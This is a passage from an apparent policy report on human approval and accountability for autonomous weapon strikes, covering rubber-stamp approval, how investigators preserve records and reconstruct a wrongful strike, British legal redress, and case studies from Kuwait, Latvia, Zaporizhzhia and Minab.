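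A drone that fires unless its operator vetoes the attack will also fire if the operator is distracted or the link breaks. Requiring approval prevents the attack in both cases. When there is time for a veto, there is usually time for approval, and approval is safer over farmland.

Governments may resist a general rule requiring human approval before a shot. In a UN transcript of the talks on autonomous weapons, Turkey's delegate rejects any reading of the draft that would require constant direct human control at every phase. Requiring approval for one shot is a much smaller demand. But approval can also be a mere formality, and Sari notes a legal incentive to make it one. Under some proposed definitions, a weapon could fall outside the rules for autonomous weapons altogether if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's choices.

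### Signs that approval has become a formality

An inspector could look for these signs in a unit's records and in its operations room:

- Operators typically approve a target in three seconds, though it takes 15 to study the picture.
- They take no longer over a distant shape in dust than over a launcher in plain view.
- The screen shows the software's label and score more prominently than the image.
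- Approving takes one click, but refusing requires a written explanation.
- Operators have to ask a superior before they recall a drone.
- Nobody has practised a recall in the past month.
- An operator who refused a target had to justify it to an annoyed commander, and nobody has refused one since.
- The operator can't name anything that would lead them to refuse.
- The commander's briefing is the same as last week's with a new date.

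A high approval rate isn't on the list, because operators should approve most of what a good drone proposes. Instructors can test whether operators are checking by adding false targets to exercises without warning. By the rule for clean missions, if an operator catches 29 in a row, instructors can say with 95% confidence that the operator misses fewer than one in ten. The false targets must include some that the software scores highly, such as a harvester labelled "launcher, 98%", because only the operator can stop those mistakes.

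## Finding who is responsible when the system does something unexpected

Suppose that in minute 19 the drone fires on a harvester and kills the driver. By evening the commander, the supplier and the driver's family may each have a different explanation, and an investigator has to find out which is right. The investigator should first preserve the records, then reconstruct what the drone sensed and did, and then compare this with the authorised use and the evidence the commander had. An investigator who starts with the comparison may be tempted to look only for records that fit an early theory.

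### Preserving the records

British policy already requires staff to take the drone out of use until someone has reviewed it. This also protects the evidence, because another flight could overwrite the drone's memory and an engineer could replace its software. Within hours, someone outside the unit should copy every file and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Neither the unit nor the supplier should be able to change the stored fingerprints.

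| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The order, with the time of every change | What did the commander authorise? |
| Her briefing and the trial reports behind it | What did she have reason to expect? |
| Fingerprints of the software, target profile and settings | Is this the system that testers examined? |
| Original sensor images, without the software's labels | What was in front of the drone? |
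| Every match score and the firing threshold | Did other vehicles come close to triggering a shot? |
| Satellite position, the drone's own estimate and signal strength | Did someone interfere with navigation? |
| The runtime monitor's log | Did the limits work? |
| The operator's screen, commands and link quality | What could the operator have noticed and stopped? |
| Names, injuries and photographs from the ground | What did the missile hit, and whom did it hurt? |

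Limited storage is a poor excuse for missing images. A camera that records 5 megabytes a second produces 9 gigabytes in half an hour, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Keeping records from a drone that destroys itself on impact is harder, because the drone has to either transmit its log before the explosion, which jamming may prevent, or carry a recorder that survives.

The operator's clock and the system's clock also have to agree. If the operator's clock runs five seconds fast, a recall sent two seconds before the shot will appear to have come three seconds after it, and an operator who did everything right will look slow. Staff should record any difference between the clocks before launch.

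### Reconstructing the strike

Investigators can run the recorded images through the same version of the software. If the new scores match those in the log, apart from small rounding differences, the investigators have reproduced the mistake. Otherwise, their copy of the software may differ from the one on the drone, or the hardware may have failed.

They can then edit the images to find out which details affected the score. Suppose the drone fires at scores above 0.80, and the harvester had a raised pipe, a spare fuel tank on its roof and a cloud of dust behind it.

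| Image | Score | Does the drone fire? |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.86 | Yes |
| Without the dust | 0.78 | No |
| Without the fuel tank | 0.71 | No |
| Without the raised pipe | 0.44 | No |

With these invented scores, the drone would have held fire if any one of the three had been missing. Editing can leave traces that affect the software, so the team should also bolt a tank to a real harvester and fly an unarmed drone over it.

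The next commander can learn from this experiment what to avoid. To judge whether the developers were careless, investigators also need the training data and the old trial logs, in case somebody had already seen a harvester score 0.79. If the drone has a planner that keeps notes, they need the notes as they were at launch.

### Comparing it with the order and the evidence

The investigators should check the strike against each limit in the order, including the area, the period, the target class, the weather and the number of missiles. They should also compare the commander's briefing with what the trial team knew on the day she signed the order.

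Hindsight can distort this comparison. Once a driver is dead, a warning on page 40 of the manual looks impossible to miss. A fairer test is to give the file to several officers who haven't heard about the strike and ask what they would expect the drone to do. If none of them mentions harvesters, the investigators should hesitate to say that the commander should have thought of them.

### Four findings

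| Finding | What the records would show | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| An error within the accepted rate | The tested software made a mistake in tested conditions, inside every limit | The officials who accepted the rate, and the state for compensation |
| Use outside the authorised limits | Someone broke a limit, and this contributed to the death | The commander or operator who broke it |
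| Wrong or withheld evidence | The briefing or trial report doesn't match the trials, or the trials missed something they should have covered | Whoever produced or hid the evidence, and whoever should have checked it |
| Enemy interference | False signals, jamming or decoys caused the strike | The enemy, and British planners if they should have prepared for it |

Investigators can't establish from a single strike that the drone's error rate is acceptable. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 missions, one mistake in the first 200 would be unlucky but plausible. The chance of two or more is under 2%, so a second death should make everyone doubt the rate. Investigators should reach this finding only after ruling out the others, because it is the most comfortable for nearly everyone involved.

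A broken limit matters less if it didn't affect the outcome. If the commander had authorised 35 minutes when the limit was 30, she should answer for that, but the extra five minutes would not have caused a death in minute 19. If the test evidence was wrong, investigators have to determine whether that was an honest mistake or concealment. Dated trial logs and messages between the testers are usually the best way to tell.

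Enemy interference is a convenient explanation, but it doesn't excuse people who expected jamming and sent a drone with no protection against it. Several findings can apply at once, as when a supplier hides a weakness to false signals and an enemy exploits it.

When records are missing, the organisation that had to keep them should answer for that and should not be allowed to presume that the drone worked properly. However, a criminal court can't convict the commander just because somebody else lost the log.

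### British routes to redress

A service inquiry, the armed forces' formal investigation, establishes causes and recommends changes but doesn't assign blame. Service police look for crimes, and one investigation can delay the other. On 25 March 2003, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* states that the inquiry into the incident took 28 months, partly because the board had to wait for the military police to finish.

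Service discipline covers carelessness that is not a war crime. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a member of the forces who performs a duty negligently can be imprisoned for up to two years. A commander who never read the manual could therefore face a court martial. The offence doesn't apply to the supplier's engineers or the civil servants who accepted the drone's risks.

The same Act lets a court martial try service personnel for conduct abroad that would be a crime in England, such as gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander owed the driver a duty of care, which is doubtful in battle, and that her carelessness was exceptionally bad. A war crimes charge requires proof of intent and knowledge, as well as the Attorney General's consent. For most other crimes on overseas operations, a 2021 Act makes prosecution exceptional after five years.

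The driver's family could sue the ministry and would have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. Combat immunity blocks negligence claims about decisions in battle. But in 2013, in a case that arose partly from the Challenger deaths, the Supreme Court refused to extend that immunity automatically to earlier decisions about equipment and training. A claim that the ministry fielded a badly tested drone might therefore survive even if a claim about the commander's order fails. A foreign family would face further obstacles. Crown act of state bars some claims over military operations that the government authorised abroad, and the 2021 Act sets a final six-year deadline for claims over deaths on overseas operations. The court may also consider secret evidence without the family present.

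Additional Protocol I can require a state to pay compensation for violations, but normally another state has to make the claim. The ministry can also pay a family without accepting liability, as it did in Afghanistan. Such a payment best suits an error within the accepted rate, because it doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. The ministry could set the terms before fielding the drone. If it plans 5,000 missions and accepts one wrongful attack in 1,000, it accepts an average of up to about five such attacks, and it should know how it will treat the victims.

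### A Tornado over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Of the four real incidents discussed here, this one has the best-established facts.

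The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the aircraft met them as it began its descent. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

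When the board described the battery as operating autonomously, it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. People rather than software decided to fire, and the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

Of the four findings, wrong evidence fits this case best. The criteria were too broad for the known Iraqi threat, and the training encouraged the crew to rely on them. The battery's commander could hardly have predicted this shot. But someone who compared the criteria with the published procedures for returning aircraft could have predicted that a friendly aircraft might resemble a missile if its identification equipment failed. That equipment could also lose power without any warning to the aircrew. The people who planned the routes, programmed the Patriot and maintained the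 Tornado each had part of this information.

Investigators identified most of the causes from the records, but the inquiry took 12 months. The Public Accounts Committee attributes part of that time to American technical data in a format that British systems couldn't easily use. Investigators never established why the Tornado didn't respond, though a power failure was the most likely reason. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Britain couldn't order the US Army to tighten its criteria, and the board asked liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

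### Oil tanks in Latvia

Two Ukrainian drones reached Latvia on 7 May 2026 and damaged four empty oil tanks in Rēzekne, but hurt nobody. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident.

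The drones may have chosen the tanks themselves, but this is still a theory. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) quotes Modris Kairišs, head of the Latvian forces' centre for unmanned systems, who pointed out that both drones struck the same point and that the tanks look like targets in Russia. The theory is plausible, since Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that AI helps some of its "middle strike" drones identify targets at the end of their flight. But a false satellite signal could have shifted both drones by the same distance, and a skilled enemy might even have steered them to the depot.

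Investigators could use the drones' logs to distinguish these explanations. If the software locked on, the logs should show a high match score followed by a turn towards the tank. If a false signal led the drones all the way, the satellite position should not match pictures of the ground below.

By May, a Ukrainian commander could have predicted that some drones would stray. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) describes crashes in all three Baltic states on 23 and 25 March, probably caused by Russian interference. It was harder to foresee that a drone would lock on to a target in the wrong country, but anyone who knew that the drones strayed and that they searched for oil tanks had the facts needed to predict it. If the theory is right, the finding should be that the incident resulted from enemy interference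 and a missing safeguard, such as disarming the drone when its position estimates disagree.

Latvia has wreckage, while Ukraine presumably has the order and the software. Latvian police opened a criminal case and passed it to the State Security Service, NV's *Latvia* reports. The public may never learn the result. When another Ukrainian drone strayed into Latvia in August, the armed forces did not disclose its model, to protect Ukrainian operations, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026). Such secrecy is understandable during a war, but it leaves other users of similar drones without a warning.

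### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone was fully autonomous. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to that petrol station and its software chose a target during the final approach. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

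The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong but comes largely from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. They recovered a small Nvidia computer containing code and pictures of the terrain, and they said the code showed which targets the drone could recognise. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but that doesn't establish what the software did that day. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the published article didn't show the wreckage of the fatal one.

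Whoever chose a petrol station in a city could have predicted that people would be nearby, whichever tank the software picked. If the report is correct, an explosion among civilians was predictable, even if the drone's failure to get round the building was unexpected. The drone's autonomy therefore matters less to the question of responsibility than the headlines suggest. Responsibility would rest mainly with the commander who gave the original order, unless the station was a lawful target and the commander had properly weighed the likely harm.

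A drone without a radio link can't transmit its log, so Russia may have the order but no record of the final approach. Ukraine has the recovered computers but not the order. Neither side alone can compare the order with what the drone did, and they are unlikely to cooperate.

### The school in Minab

According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible for the Minab school strike of 28 February 2026 and that the error came from out-of-date intelligence. The school had once been part of a military site, but Drone Wars UK notes that a wall had separated it from the site for at least nine years. The missile may have done exactly what its users expected at a place they had misunderstood, so autonomous targeting in flight does not seem to have caused the strike.

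The more serious allegations concern what people knew before the order. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that sources told CNN senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the information about the school as early as 2019. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had reassessed more than a thousand possible targets in days, although similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

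If these accounts are right, a commander who saw the warnings could have predicted that some targets were out of date, though perhaps not that this one was a school. Even if only 1% of a thousand entries were badly wrong, that would be ten sites. The finding would be that the evidence was wrong, but that wouldn't excuse the people who ignored the warnings. If nobody passed the warnings to the commander who gave the order, whoever left them out would bear more of the responsibility.

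The records could probably settle much of this, because a database can log each warning, who opened it and who overrode it. Access has been the main obstacle. CNN's sources said that analysts completed two stages of a standard damage review within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. They also said US Central Command restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

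The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon still hadn't published a report, according to Drone Wars UK. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, as Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

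### Recording harm to civilians

Even the number of dead in Minab is uncertain. Drone Wars UK gives at least 157, and Iranian state media reported 182. A military that doesn't look for civilian deaths may not know it has anything to investigate.

Britain faces this criticism too. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, links concern about British plans for autonomous targeting to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. When its air campaign against Islamic State drew similar criticism, the ministry replied that it analysed the data from every strike and took great care to avoid civilian casualties. It acknowledged only one civilian death from the thousands of bombs and missiles used in Iraq and Syria.

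Checking every strike is good practice, but aircraft cameras can't show who was inside a building. Autonomous weapons make the problem worse. If a drone misidentifies a harvester as a launcher and kills the driver, its log will list the harvester as a launcher, and staff who count wrongful attacks from the logs could record the driver's death as a success.

Poor recording also makes the drone look safer than it is. If it attacks wrongly on 1 mission in 200, but staff discover only a fifth of these attacks, the recorded rate will be 1 in 1,000 and the drone will seem to satisfy claim C. The ministry should therefore open a harm record for every strike, mark unknown casualties as unknown rather than zero, and seek reports from hospitals, local officials and families. In enemy-held areas, gathering this information will often be slow and the results incomplete, and the published error rate should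 come with an estimate of how many cases staff may have missed.

### What each finding should change

| Finding | Error rate | Permitted use | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the accepted rate | Add the mistake and recalculate | Add the newly known weakness to the limits | Continue if the evidence still supports the claim |
| Outside the limits | Record it separately from authorised missions | Enforce the limit by machine if possible | Continue after fixing the training or controls |
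| Wrong or withheld evidence | Discard the affected results | Narrow it to what sound evidence covers | Suspend until someone repeats the tests |
| Enemy interference | Stop applying the old rate where the enemy can do it again | Exclude those places | Suspend if nobody can tell where they are |

Suppose the drone completed 2,995 clean trial missions and then 400 in service, one of which included a wrongful attack. If the missions are comparable, one mistake in 3,395 supports an upper limit of only about 1 wrongful attack in 700 missions, with 95% confidence. Claim C may still be true, but the evidence no longer supports it. Supporting it after one mistake would take 4,740 missions in total, or 1,345 more clean ones, although extending the count after a mistake leaves slightly less than 95% confidence. The ministry would have to fly those missions unarmed, openly accept a looser tolerance,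 or restrict the drone to missions with fewer vehicles.

Because the clean missions tested the old software, it may be safer to keep that version and ban missions during the harvest until the engineers have tested the corrected one. It is reasonable to leave breaches of the limits out of the error rate, unless units break the same limit every week. Those breaches are then part of normal use, and the lawyers should review the drone again.

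Without waiting for the final report, someone outside the unit should send other commanders a provisional warning within hours, even if the warning says only "Do not use near harvesters until further notice."
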